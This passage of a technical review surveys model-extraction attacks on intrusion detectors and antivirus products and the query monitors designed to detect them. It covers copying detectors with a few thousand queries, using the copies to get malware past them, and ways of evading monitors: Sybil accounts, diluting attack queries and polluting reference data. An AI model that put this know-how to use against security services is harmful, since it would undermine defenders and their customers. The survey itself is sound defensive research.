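Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection in IoT Systems*, went further and trained their surrogate without any of the target's answers. They attacked Kitsune, a detector built on autoencoders, which are networks that compress a feature vector and then reconstruct it. Because Kitsune's autoencoders train only on normal traffic, they reconstruct normal vectors well and unusual ones badly. Kitsune flags a packet when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

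The researchers built their own version of Kitsune and trained its main component on 50,000 benign packets. Their attacker has a device on the same network, knows how Kitsune computes its features, and passively records traffic. The attacker trained a shadow model of the same design on 5,000 benign packets and used the shadow model's training errors to set its threshold.

Qiu and colleagues call this model extraction, but it doesn't fit the usual definition because they never use the target's verdicts to train the shadow model. They also don't report a fidelity figure. The evidence that the two models are alike is indirect. On average, 94.31% of the malicious packets they altered with the help of the shadow model got past the target, which is high transferability.

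If this result holds outside the laboratory, a query monitor can't detect such an attacker during the copying, because the attacker sends no queries. But the attacker needs access to the inside of the network, which a customer of a cloud service doesn't have in other customers' networks. The copying is also easier because Kitsune's design is public and the attacker can record the same kind of traffic that the target learned from. A detector with a secret feature set, trained on attacks from many organisations, would be much harder to reproduce this way.

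### Do the two models use the same features?

In *Roubo de Modelo para Ataque Adversarial em Sistemas de Detecção de Intrusão*, published in Brazil in 2024, Moreira, Rocha and colleagues asked whether a surrogate relies on the same features as its target. Two models can be equally accurate while relying on different features, and an intruder would like to know which properties of a flow matter most to the detector.

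The target models were six types of classifier trained on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of simulated attacks and normal traffic, and they returned only hard labels. The attacker queries the target with real flows from the same collection and makes an equal number of synthetic flows from them. The synthetic flows take their labels from the real ones, so they need no queries. The attacker trains a decision tree on both sets, estimates how much each feature contributes to the output of the tree and of the target, and compares the 15 most important features of each. If the estimated overlap is above 60%, the attack ends. Otherwise the attacker adds 400 real flows and tries again.

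For five of the six targets, 400 flows were enough, with an estimated overlap of 81% to 93%. The sixth, a random forest, took 3,600 flows and reached an estimated overlap of 67%. Against two classifiers for Internet-of-Things traffic, the attack needed 400 flows in three of the four target-surrogate pairings and 3,200 in the fourth.

These counts seem to leave out a large share of the queries. To estimate a feature's contribution, the program swaps feature values between flows, queries the target with many of these mixed vectors, and records how the target's answer changes. The paper counts only the real flows and doesn't report the extra queries.

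The overlap estimate was also rough. In the one case the team checked directly, target and surrogate shared eight of their top 15 features, or 53.3%. The paper gives the estimate's error as about 0.13%, but it appears to be about 13 percentage points, the gap between 53.3% and the 66.7% estimated for the random forest. Eight shared features is still clearly better than chance, since two random lists of 15 drawn from at least 77 features would share about three.

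Even the direct comparison is hard to interpret, because many flow features are near-duplicates. Both models relied on the standard deviation of packet length, but only the target's list also included the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. This counts as a difference even though both models use the same information. Moreira and colleagues report no fidelity figure for the finished copies, so their 400 flows can't be compared with the query counts for copying a detector's verdicts.

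### Antivirus products and a few thousand files

Malware researchers have worked with commercial products as well as models they trained themselves. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) copied three public malware classifiers and four leading antivirus products for home users, all of which returned only "benign" or "malware". Rigaki and Garcia measured agreement at a fixed false-positive rate of 1% or lower, a constraint that few of the image studies needed to consider.

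Their attacker uses active learning and splits the query budget in the same proportions as Pal's team did. With 4,000 queries, it uses 800 files to check progress, 400 to start with and 2,800 sent in rounds.

Two changes to the surrogate let it learn more from each answer. The first design, dualFFNN, receives each file's true class as an extra input and learns how the target's verdict differs from it. An attacker normally knows which of their files are malware, so this is realistic for evasion, but the copy can't serve as a malware detector. It agreed with the public classifiers on 97.8% to 99% of test files, after queries amounting to less than 4% of the original training set. For the Ember classifier, trained on 600,000 labelled files, 4% would be 24,000 queries.

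Some of the agreement comes from the true class. A surrogate that only repeated the true class would agree with the target whenever the target was right, so it would reach 97% agreement with a 97% accurate target without any queries. Agreement figures for this kind of surrogate are therefore informative only alongside the target's own accuracy.

The other design trains on the target's answers, which get 80% of the weight, and on a large public collection of labelled feature vectors. Against the antivirus products, it reached 97% agreement or more with at most 4,000 queries. The attacker didn't know the products' features, model types or training data. The test was also fairly demanding because the researchers used files first seen up to August 2019 for the attack and later ones for the test.

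Sending 4,000 queries at 1,000 a day would take four days. Collecting suitable files was harder. An antivirus product needs real files to scan, but public malware collections often contain only extracted features or leave out the benign files. Rigaki and Garcia had to assemble their own collection of over 176,000 files, from which they drew the queries and test files.

Their copies were less useful for evasion than the agreement figures suggest. Malware altered with the help of a copy got past two of the four products in over 40% of cases for most copies, but did poorly against the other two. Testing on the product itself worked better, but it was very slow, and the researchers found that it was easily detected when the product was connected to the internet. The slowness and the risk of detection are practical reasons to want a copy even when the original is available.

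### Eight million queries per product

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used far more queries. Its system, AVHunter, copied 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and ESET, with an average agreement of 97.43%. Each copy predicts both the product's verdict and which small parts of a file that verdict depends on.

Learning about those parts took an average of 66.53 queries per malware file, or about eight million queries per product for the 120,573 malware files in the data set. The benign files needed far fewer. The researchers ran the products on their own computers through command-line tools, using offline versions of two of them, and none had a limit on queries. At the reported 1.91 seconds per file, the work would take under three days per product. If a cloud service allowed only 1,000 calls a day, the same work would take 22 years.

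The team also trained both of Rigaki and Garcia's designs on its own files, using about 200,000 verdicts per product. The better design averaged 94.67% agreement. AVHunter's training files required about 34 times as many queries, and its disagreement was about half as high, at 2.57% compared with 5.33%. Part of the improvement may come from AVHunter's different architecture, which reads a file's raw bytes. Rigaki and Garcia had reported higher agreement with 4,000 queries, so the choice of products and test files also matters.

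#### These copies did learn the targets' mistakes

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, surrogates reproduced between 21% and 51% of their targets' errors. The antivirus results look very different. With two classes, the number of shared errors follows from three published figures. If a is the target's accuracy, b the surrogate's accuracy and g their agreement, both models are wrong on a share of files equal to

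(1 + g − a − b) / 2

The 11 products had an average accuracy of 91.46%, and AVHunter's copies averaged 91.04%. Given the 97.43% agreement between them, the products and their copies both misclassified the same 7.5% of files. The products misclassified 8.5% in total, so the copies reproduced about 87% of their mistakes. F-Prot classified only 66.22% of files correctly, and its copy reproduced about 98% of its mistakes.

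There are two likely reasons. A surrogate for a ten-class image classifier can be wrong about a photograph in nine ways, while a surrogate for a malware detector can be wrong about a file in only one. Also, an antivirus product that lacks a rule for a malware family will miss the whole family, and a surrogate can learn that regular pattern. An intrusion detector with similar gaps would be a better target for evasion than the image experiments imply.

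A copy can agree with its target on over 97% of files and still be a poor guide to how the target classifies altered ones. Two general evasion methods that used only the copies' verdicts got malware past the products in 9.43% and 20.87% of cases on average. When Yang and colleagues also used the copies' predictions about which parts of a file mattered, the rate was 83.78%.

The experiment covers only static detection, in which the product examines a file without running it. The researchers note that cloud analysis or monitoring of the running program could still catch the same malware. They also focused on the 93.26% of samples whose detection depended on fewer than 20 places in the file. The rest may involve the more complex kind of learned classifier that a cloud-hosted intrusion detector would use.

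The results so far measure several different things:

| Study | Targets | Queries per target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FMSA* | Network intrusion detectors | Several budgets compared | 88.9% accuracy, 90.1% similarity |
| Qiu and colleagues | Kitsune, rebuilt by the researchers | None for training | 94.31% of altered packets passed; no agreement figure |
| Moreira and colleagues | Six flow classifiers | 400 to 3,600 flows, plus uncounted queries | 67–93% estimated overlap in top features |
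| Rigaki and Garcia | Three public malware classifiers | Under 4% of the training set's size | 97.8–99% agreement |
| Rigaki and Garcia | Four antivirus products | Up to 4,000 | 97% agreement or more |
| Yang and colleagues | Eleven antivirus products | About 8 million | 97.43% agreement |

The 4,000-query result is probably the best guide to how many queries it takes to copy a hosted detector that returns only labels, since the targets were commercial products and the attacker knew little about them. However, it comes from tests on files, and network traffic poses several further difficulties.

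### Vectors that no traffic could produce

Flow features constrain one another, unlike pixel values, which form a valid image in any combination, even if it looks like noise. For example, if the standard deviation of packet length is 20 bytes, the variance must be 400. Kitsune's features include the average packet sizes of two related streams and a "magnitude", the square root of the sum of their squares. If the averages are 300 and 400 bytes, the magnitude must be 500. A randomly generated vector will almost never satisfy these constraints.

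Interpolating between real flows can also break the rules that link their features, such as variance being the square of the standard deviation. If one flow has a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100, and another has 20 and 400, the point halfway between them has a standard deviation of 15 and a variance of 250, when it should be 225. Moreira's team created some of its synthetic flows this way but did not send them to the target. The target did classify vectors with swapped values, which can break the same rules.

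In experiments with direct access, the attacker skips the difficulty of producing feature vectors from real traffic, but a provider could catch vectors with inconsistent values by checking the arithmetic. A provider that accepts only packets doesn't need the check, because the attacker has to find traffic that produces the desired features. Qiu and colleagues describe this as difficult because the software mixes many packet properties together. Each Kitsune feature also depends on earlier packets in the same stream, so the same packet can get different verdicts depending on what came before it. Some properties can't change at all, such as the size of the ARP requests that devices use to find one another on a local network.

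An attacker can still replay recorded traffic, whose features are consistent by construction, but can no longer choose inputs freely.

### Rare attacks and faulty benchmarks

The test sets in these studies contain a far higher share of malicious examples than a real network does. Half of AVHunter's test files are malware. Qiu's team used the Mirai recording, named after malware that takes over household devices, in which 84% of the packets are labelled malicious. High agreement between a copy and the original classifier on such data can mean much less in ordinary use.

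Suppose a surrogate agrees with its target on 97% of the flows that the target flags and 97% of those it passes. On a network with a million flows a day, of which the target flags 1%, the surrogate flags 9,700 of those 10,000 flows and another 29,700 that the target passes. About three out of four of the surrogate's alarms are therefore ones that the target wouldn't raise. This might be acceptable to an attacker who only wants to evade the target, but one who wants a working detector could hardly use it.

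Some attack types are also very rare. Only 11 of the roughly 2.8 million flows in CIC-IDS2017 belong to Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory. About one in 64 random samples of 4,000 flows would include any of them. Merging all attacks into a single "malicious" class, as Moreira's team did, makes the task easier but hides whether the copy has learned anything about the rare types.

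Benchmark data sets also contain errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined CIC-IDS2017 in 2021 and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of its traffic records. One fault was in the software that groups packets into flows. It ended a flow at the first packet signalling that the connection was closing, so the few packets that followed became a separate, meaningless flow. NSL-KDD, another popular benchmark, was made by removing duplicates from a 1999 data set, where they were about three quarters of the records, but its traffic still comes from a 1998 simulation of a US military network.

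Wrong labels distort a copy's accuracy more directly than its fidelity, which measures agreement with the original model rather than with the labels. On the Mirai recording, Kitsune appeared to miss about 10% of the malicious packets, which Qiu's team attributes to normal traffic that the data set labels as malicious.

Duplicates inflate both measures. If 75% of the test records also appear among the attacker's queries, a surrogate that has memorised those and agrees with the target on only 60% of the new ones still agrees with it on 90% overall. The target may also learn an accidental cue, such as leftover fragments of connections that occur mostly in attack traffic, and a rule that simple takes few queries to copy. Query counts from flawed data are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a detector trained on real traffic.

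### Detectors that change

A copied detector also becomes outdated as networks acquire new devices and services, attackers change their methods, and providers update their detectors in response. InSecLab's *A Class-incremental and Few-shot learning model for Intrusion detection under Concept drift* (2026) assumes that detectors must keep learning after deployment because the traffic they were trained on stops being representative. Rigaki and Garcia wanted an attack fast enough that antivirus updates would not defeat it.

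Yang and colleagues measured how their copies aged by comparing them with later versions of seven of the products. Average agreement fell from 97.53% to 96.39% after three months and to 95.94% after seven, a total drop of 1.59 percentage points. Agreement fell most for Windows Defender, from 97.29% to 95.00%, and by only 0.21% for ESET. The comparison excluded the other four products because they relied on offline tools or had been discontinued.

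The researchers used the same test files each time, and on those files the old copies' disagreement with the product rose from 2.47% to 4.06%, an increase of almost two thirds. Agreement on current files probably fell faster. A product that recognised a piece of malware in the first month is unlikely to stop recognising it later, and updates mainly add detection of new malware, on which the old copies were never tested.

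Yang's team suggests more frequent updates as a defence, but their figures give little reason to expect much from routine updates, at least for attacks the detector already recognises. Retraining an intrusion detector could change more verdicts at once than adding an antivirus rule, because retraining can shift the whole decision boundary, while a rule affects only the files that match it.

Retraining normally requires many labelled attacks. InSecLab's system uses a simplified form of MAML to learn new attack types from a few examples, and replays stored examples of old ones so that it can still detect them. The same technique that lets Fan's attacker adapt a surrogate with few answers could therefore let a provider change the target more often. An attacker could update a prepared surrogate with new answers, but would have to use part of the query budget again after every change.

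## Experiments with monitors that watch the stream of queries

A query monitor has to raise an alarm before an attacker collects enough answers to copy the classifier, without flagging honest customers. Most published monitors do both fairly well in laboratory tests, which usually use simulated customers and images as queries. Each monitor relies on some difference between attackers and customers, which may be small or absent for an intrusion detector.

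### Counting queries

The simplest monitor counts each client's queries and raises an alarm above a threshold. This works only if attackers send more queries than customers do. That is plausible for a data-free attack that takes millions of queries on a service whose customers send hundreds, but not for many intrusion detectors. A company that submits a million flows a day sends 250 times as many queries as Rigaki and Garcia needed to copy an antivirus product. With a threshold high enough to avoid flagging that company, the monitor would miss the copying.

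Counting requests also fails when one party controls many accounts. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that each of several colluding clients can stay under a request limit.

### Measuring what a client could have learned

Two clients can send the same number of queries and learn very different amounts about a model. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues therefore tried to measure how much the answers sent to each client reveal. Their target models were decision trees hosted on BigML.

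In their first method, the monitor trains its own tree on the client's queries and answers, as an attacker would. It then sorts a validation set S, supplied by the model's owner, through that tree and computes the information gain, which is the drop in entropy:

Gain = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) · Entropy(Sₗ), summed over the leaves

Here Sₗ is the part of the validation set that ends up in leaf l. The "extraction status" is this gain as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree.

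Suppose the validation set is half attacks and half benign flows, so its entropy is 1 bit. The client's tree sorts the set into two equal leaves, each 90% pure. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.47, so the gain is 0.53. If the owner's tree has a gain of 0.80, the extraction status is 0.53/0.80, or 66%.

The second method measures coverage of the feature space. For each leaf of the target tree, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature that the client has submitted. Suppose a leaf accepts flows of 40 to 60 packets lasting 0 to 10 seconds, and the client's queries there ranged from 45 to 55 packets and from 2 to 7 seconds. The queries span half of each range, so they cover a quarter of the leaf. The monitor adds up the coverage for each class and weights the classes by how common they are. The method needs little storage but works only for continuous features.

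Both scores roughly followed the quality of the attacker's copy, though coverage followed it more closely than information gain did. The team also had ten clients run the path-finding attack on the same tree. After 1,000 queries each, the status was 28% for a single client, 51% for three clients together and 69% for five. To select a group of five from 10,000 clients, the monitor repeatedly adds the client who raises the score most. This takes about 50,000 evaluations, whereas checking every possible group would take about 8 × 10¹⁷.

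Kesarwani and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and there is reason to expect a high one, since an honest customer's answers can also train a copy. When Yao and colleagues ran a neural-network version of the monitor, honest clients got high scores, while the synthetic queries of two data-free attacks got low ones. The score measures what a client could do with the answers, not what the client intends, so it may be more useful for setting prices, which Kesarwani's team also suggests, than for raising alarms.

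### Distances between one client's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues looked for a sign of the attack in the queries themselves. Their monitor, *PRADA* (2018), works as follows for each client:

1. Measure the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query that got the same label.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
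3. Compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve and lower when they don't.
4. Raise an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and the researchers expected distances between honest queries to do much the same. An attacker who keeps altering earlier images by a fixed amount produces many distances of almost the same size, which form a spike.

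On a classifier of handwritten digits, the monitor raised no false alarms. It detected Papernot's attack after 120 queries and an attack by Tramèr's team after 5,560. Papernot's attack began with 100 real images and the Tramèr attack with 5,000 random images, so both alarms came soon after the attacker began constructing queries.

PRADA has difficulty detecting an attacker who sends existing data instead of constructing queries. In *D-ADD*, Mei and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with real photographs from a related collection. To catch 95% of these attack queries, PRADA would have had to flag 95.5% of the honest ones.

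In the tests with traffic signs, the monitor missed one attack until the researchers raised the threshold to 0.94. At that setting, it often raised false alarms for a simulated car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Network traffic has similar patterns. For example, a computer that checks for updates every few minutes produces a long run of almost identical flows.

*PRADA* reports false-positive rates as the share of 50-query blocks with at least one alarm. At a threshold of 0.90, the rate for traffic signs was 0.6%. A customer sending a million flows a day fills 20,000 such blocks, so the same rate would mean alarms in 120 of them a day.

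Juuti's team considered an attacker who knows the threshold and adds useless queries to make the distances look normal. They estimated that this would take three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself. The true number is probably higher, because they only calculated the distances the attacker would need, and their simple attempts to produce queries with those distances failed. Even an imperfect monitor could therefore delay the attacker for a long time when combined with a rate limit. The researchers concede that an attacker with enough accounts can evade the monitor.

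#### A similar test on network flows

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tried a distance-based monitor on intrusion detectors in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. They trained three neural networks on a public dataset of simulated traffic with 14 types of attack. Their attacker repeatedly changed the timing of a malicious flow until the detector let it through.

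The monitor keeps up to 500 recent flows from each IP address. A neural network trained to place similar flows close together reduces each flow to three numbers. For every new flow, the monitor computes the average distance to its 200 nearest neighbours and raises an alarm if that average is very small.

Four of the five attacks set off the alarm at the 201st query, the earliest possible, and the fifth did so by the 208th. One attack run used 35,215 queries, so the warning came early. The researchers found no false positives on simulated traffic streams.

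This evidence is about evasion, though, where the attacker sends many versions of one flow. Someone copying the whole classifier wants varied queries, and some active-learning rules are designed to avoid near-duplicates. The monitor would probably flag a binary search along one feature but not a few thousand different recorded flows. Blocking an IP address also works better against traffic that passes a sensor than against a customer who submits feature vectors through an account.

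### Distance from the training data

Several monitors compare a client's queries with the data that the provider used to train the classifier. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, call theirs VarDetect. A neural network condenses each image to 32 numbers, after training to put normal images in one region and noisy versions of them in another. The monitor then compares the client's latest 100 queries with the training data, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

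MMD = ‖ average of φ(a) − average of φ(b) ‖

Here a runs over one sample, b runs over the other, and φ turns each item into a list of properties. If φ(x) is just x, the statistic compares only averages, so it is zero for {4, 6} and {0, 10}, which both average 5. If φ(x) is (x, x²), the statistic also compares the averages of the squares, which are 26 and 50. In practice, φ covers so many properties that almost any difference between two distributions shows up, given enough data.

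The researchers tested two kinds of honest user, one with familiar images and one with images from classes the model had never seen, such as new types of road sign. At a threshold of 0.25, the monitor flagged the users with unfamiliar images on two of three tasks. At 0.5, it accepted all honest users and caught all three kinds of attacker. At 1.0, it missed attackers who sent unrelated photographs on two tasks. A provider would have to find a threshold that works as well as 0.5 did here without knowing what the attacks look like.

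Blocking flagged clients hurt some copies much more than others. An attacker who sent unrelated photographs to the traffic-sign classifier got a copy with 6.74% accuracy, down from 93.96% without the monitor. An attacker who queried the clothing classifier with altered versions of a few real images got a copy with 75.5% accuracy, compared with 84.66% without the monitor. When this attacker used the copy to make altered inputs, 63% of them fooled the target, compared with 69% without the monitor. The monitor can't act until it has 100 queries, and by then an attacker with some good data may already have a useful copy.

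Pal and colleagues also diluted the attacks with honest queries. The monitor caught almost all of them when attack queries made up 15% of the stream, but at 5% it no longer did so with the usual threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the diluted attacks but also flag more honest users.

#### Using the target's own features

FDINet, the monitor by Yao's team, uses the target's internal calculations to measure how far a query is from typical training examples of the predicted class at five layers of the network. A second classifier turns these distances into a verdict, and the monitor averages the verdicts over a batch of queries. With batches of 50, its detection rates were 80% to 100% across six attacks on four image classifiers, with false-positive rates of at most 4.1%.

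The second classifier needs examples of abnormal inputs. For three of the four targets, Yao's team took these from the same collections that two of the simulated attackers used, though not the same images. A real provider wouldn't know which collection an attacker would use. For the fourth target, a face classifier, the team used a different collection from the attackers', and the detection rates for those two attacks were still 84% and 97%, so the overlap doesn't fully explain the result.

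The comparison with PRADA is less informative because PRADA doesn't start testing until it has more than 100 distances, so it detected nothing in any of the 50-query tests. With batches of 500 queries, it detected 97% to 100% of the batches from two attacks that alter real images and at most 39% of the batches from the other four attacks.

The *D-ADD* monitor needs no examples of abnormal inputs and keeps only the last 16 or 32 queries from each account. It groups them by predicted class, then compares each group's average and spread with those of the training data. For a single feature, the distance is

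(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. If benign training flows have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the client's have 13 and 6, the distance is 9 + 16 = 25. The monitor weights each class by its share of the client's queries. An unusual mix of classes therefore doesn't look suspicious in itself, which would help a customer whose network is under heavy attack.

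With thresholds set to catch 95% of attack queries, the false-positive rate was between 0% and 4.8% when images from honest users came from the same source as the training data, and between 2.0% and 5.8% when they came from another collection. The second test is more realistic, but its images still showed the same digits or the same kinds of object as the training data. The traffic of a hospital that joins a service trained on office traffic might differ much more.

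Mei and colleagues assume that honest queries are, overall, more similar to the training data than an attacker's queries, and they say the detection problem is unsolvable otherwise. They leave out attackers with plenty of suitable data, who could train their own model. This exclusion makes sense for theft, but someone planning an intrusion wants to find the errors of one particular detector and may well have ordinary network traffic to query it with.

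### Looking across clients

All of these per-client monitors have less evidence about each account when an attacker spreads queries across Sybil identities (multiple fake accounts). A provider can respond by looking for accounts that behave alike or by testing the traffic from all accounts together.

Yao's team ran the first of these experiments. For each pair of clients, their monitor tests whether the average feature distances differ, and it treats the two as colluding if it finds no significant difference. On a simulated service with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them colluding, the team reports an accuracy above 91%.

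Each of those clients sent 50,000 queries, so the experiment doesn't cover an attacker who sends only a few queries from each account. With few queries, a significance test usually finds no difference between honest clients either, so this monitor would count them as colluding. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of clients. A service with 10,000 clients has about 50 million pairs, so a false-positive rate of 1% per pair would produce some 500,000 false matches. Two offices of the same company might match because they run the same software.

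*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) takes the second approach, but for language models rather than intrusion detectors. Its monitor uses MMD to compare a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, with past honest traffic. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the MMD values between batches of honest traffic, so the provider needs no attack data.

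Across 14 pairings of attack and honest text, the monitor flagged 0.3% of honest windows. Its detection rate depended on the attacker's share of the window:

| Attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Detection requires large windows. In a smaller test in which 5% of the queries were attack queries, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

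On a busy service, even 5% of queries would be a very large attack. If customers send a million queries a day and an attacker sends 4,000, the attacker's share is 0.4%, or six queries per window, which the test would probably not detect. A provider could run the test on smaller groups of accounts, such as those opened in the same week, but would have to guess which accounts to group together.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who prefers queries that resemble honest ones. On one text-classification task, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, while the copy's agreement with its target fell from 78% to 70%.

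Polluted reference data did more damage. When 1% of the supposedly honest traffic came from the attacker, detection at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% came from the attacker, the monitor flagged 62.7% of honest windows. An attacker who is already active when the provider collects its reference data could therefore make the monitor useless without intending to.

The same study suggests that a monitor designed for one type of data may not work on another. With its original rules, PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of honest streams of text queries and 49.0% of attack streams, which is no better than chance.

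### FlowGuard: judging each query alone

A monitor that judges each query separately needs neither account names nor a query history. SAME, a 2024 design, works this way, scoring each query by how well a neural network can reconstruct it. So does *FlowGuard*, which Schwarzer and colleagues at Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published in June 2026 for intrusion detectors in energy systems. They assume an attacker who has no real data, receives only hard labels and controls many accounts.

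FlowGuard estimates how probable a query is among legitimate ones and blocks it before it reaches the classifier if the probability is too low. It makes this estimate with a continuous normalizing flow, a neural network that gradually moves random points from a bell curve until they are distributed like real data. The researchers draw straight lines from random points to real examples and train the network to predict the direction and speed of travel at points along each line.

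Because the movement is reversible, the monitor can start from a query x and run it backwards to a point z₀ on the bell curve. The log-likelihood of the query is then

log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − (total stretching along the way)

where p₀ is the height of the bell curve. The second term is there because stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space. Suppose there is one feature and the flow simply triples every number. A query of 3 goes back to 1, near the middle of the curve, and has a log-likelihood of −2.5. A query of 15 goes back to 5, far out in the tail, and gets −14.5. A threshold of −6 would pass the first and block the second.

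The tests used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85% accuracy and two data-free attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE. DisGUIDE relies on disagreement between several surrogates. For each combination of monitor and attack, the researchers sent about 200 attack queries and 200 real photographs. They first sent all the attack queries from one client, then spread the same number over 100 clients.

| Attack | Clients | PRADA | FDINet | FlowGuard |
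|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 1 | 84.0% | 54.5% | 96.5% |
| MAZE | 100 | 0% | 50.0% | 96.5% |
| DisGUIDE | 1 | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DisGUIDE | 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| *False-positive rate* | *either* | *0%* | *53%* | *17%* |

The design of the test made PRADA's collapse inevitable. With 200 queries spread over 100 clients, each client sends two, which is too few for any statistic about the pattern of one client's queries to work. The single-client results also suggest that PRADA needs a minimum number of queries. It missed 32 of the 200 MAZE queries, and the published DisGUIDE figures fit 32 misses out of 192. The likely explanation is that PRADA has a warm-up period of 32 queries and caught everything after it.

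FlowGuard's score was also bound to stay stable whatever the number of accounts, because its calculation doesn't use account identity. A more useful test would use as many queries as the attack needs. MAZE used 30 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, so 100 accounts would each send 300,000, more than enough for a per-client monitor to analyze. Sybil identities are a much bigger problem when an attack needs only a few thousand queries in total.

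In FlowGuard's favour, it recognised nearly all of the synthetic images with no examples of attacks to learn from. Even this result comes from one run per condition, on photographs rather than network traffic. It may not hold for flow records, because generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, as Schwarzer's team acknowledges. The team also says that an attacker who takes the density model into account could narrow the gap, and limits its claims to data-free attacks. Replayed real traffic would presumably look legitimate.

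The 17% false-positive rate is a serious obstacle to using the filter as tested. The filter flagged 34 of 200 real photographs, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 12% to 23%. At 17%, a customer with a million flows a day would lose the verdicts on 170,000 of them. The provider could instead let every query through and raise an alarm only when most of a client's queries look improbable, which would quite easily distinguish a client with 17% of queries flagged from one with 96.5%. But the monitor would then be counting per client again, so Sybil identities would again be a problem.

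### Few attackers among many customers

Even a much lower false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because very few clients are copying the classifier. Suppose five of a service's 10,000 clients are copying it, and the monitor catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients. On average, the monitor would raise 4.5 true alarms (5 × 0.9) and about 100 false ones (9,995 × 0.01), so only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

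In general, if a share π of clients are attackers, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With five attackers among 10,000 clients and 90% detection, this gives:

| False-positive rate per client | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 82% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add half a true alarm on average, so lowering the false-positive rate would help much more.

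If the monitor tests every client daily and its errors fall on different clients each day, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 3,000 false alarms a month. If the same unusual customers set it off every day, the operator can investigate each one once and then ignore further alarms from them. That keeps the workload manageable, but it also lets those customers, and anyone who steals their credentials, copy the classifier without being investigated.

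Laboratory tests are too small to establish the false-alarm rates that a provider needs. PRADA raised no false alarms on digits, but that test had only 15 simulated clients. A monitor that wrongly flagged 18% of clients would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 15. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1% would take around 3,000 honest clients with no false alarms.

If two monitors each had 90% detection and 1% false positives, and their errors were independent, requiring both to flag a customer would catch four of the five attackers and raise one false alarm. But a customer whom one monitor wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by the other too, so requiring both would prevent fewer false alarms than this.

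### When honest customers send strange traffic

Legitimate customers of an intrusion detector violate many of these assumptions. Large customers send more queries than an attacker needs. During a flood attack, a customer's sensor may record thousands of nearly identical flows, the pattern that Zhang and colleagues use as a warning sign. Companies also scan their own networks for weaknesses and hire testers to break in, which may produce flows unlike anything in the training data. A security firm that protects dozens of clients through one account sends a mixture of flows that matches no single network.

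A false alarm can also do more harm on an intrusion-detection service than on an image service. A provider that blocks a customer during a flood attack removes the protection when the customer most needs it. A filter that rejects improbable queries would tend to withhold verdicts on new kinds of attack, since those are also unlike past traffic. Calling the customer after an alarm is safer than cutting off the service, but the provider then has to make a hundred calls to find four or five attackers.

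An attacker with a real network may look more normal than the attackers in the image experiments, most of whom had little or no suitable data and had to send synthetic inputs or unrelated photographs. A paying customer has a steady supply of genuine flows. If they only record the verdicts and train a surrogate on them, their queries are the same as an honest customer's. A monitor that sees only the queries can't catch them unless they start choosing queries that ordinary use wouldn't produce.

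Intrusion-detection providers have some evidence that image services lack. They can check whether a flow's features are arithmetically consistent and whether its addresses and times fit the customer's network. They can also compare a customer's queries with its earlier ones, for example a hospital's queries this month with those from last month. This should reduce false alarms from unusual networks, but a customer who has been extracting the model since the first day has no clean history for comparison. Liu's results on polluted reference data suggest that this could be a serious weakness.

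None of these experiments tested a monitor on the extraction of a network-flow classifier. Zhang and colleagues used flows but studied evasion, while the others studied extraction with images, text or tables such as tax records. A convincing test would run a monitor for months on the traffic of many real customers, including some under attack, and count the alarms per customer before adding any extraction queries.

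## Experiments with answers that reveal less

A provider that can't tell an attacker from a customer can still make each answer less useful for training a copy, or harder to get. Honest clients receive the same answers, so an experiment has to measure both what they lose and how good the copy gets.

### Rounding scores or withholding them

The simplest measure is to return fewer decimals. The two-feature detector with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 answered three queries with probabilities of 0.3775, 0.8176 and 0.1824. Rounded to one decimal, these become 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, and the attacker computes weights of 1.79 and −0.98 and a bias of −0.41. Even this heavy rounding barely moves the boundary in this case. The copy starts flagging at x₁ = 0.23 instead of 0.25 when x₂ is 0, and at 0.77 instead of 0.75 when x₂ is 1.

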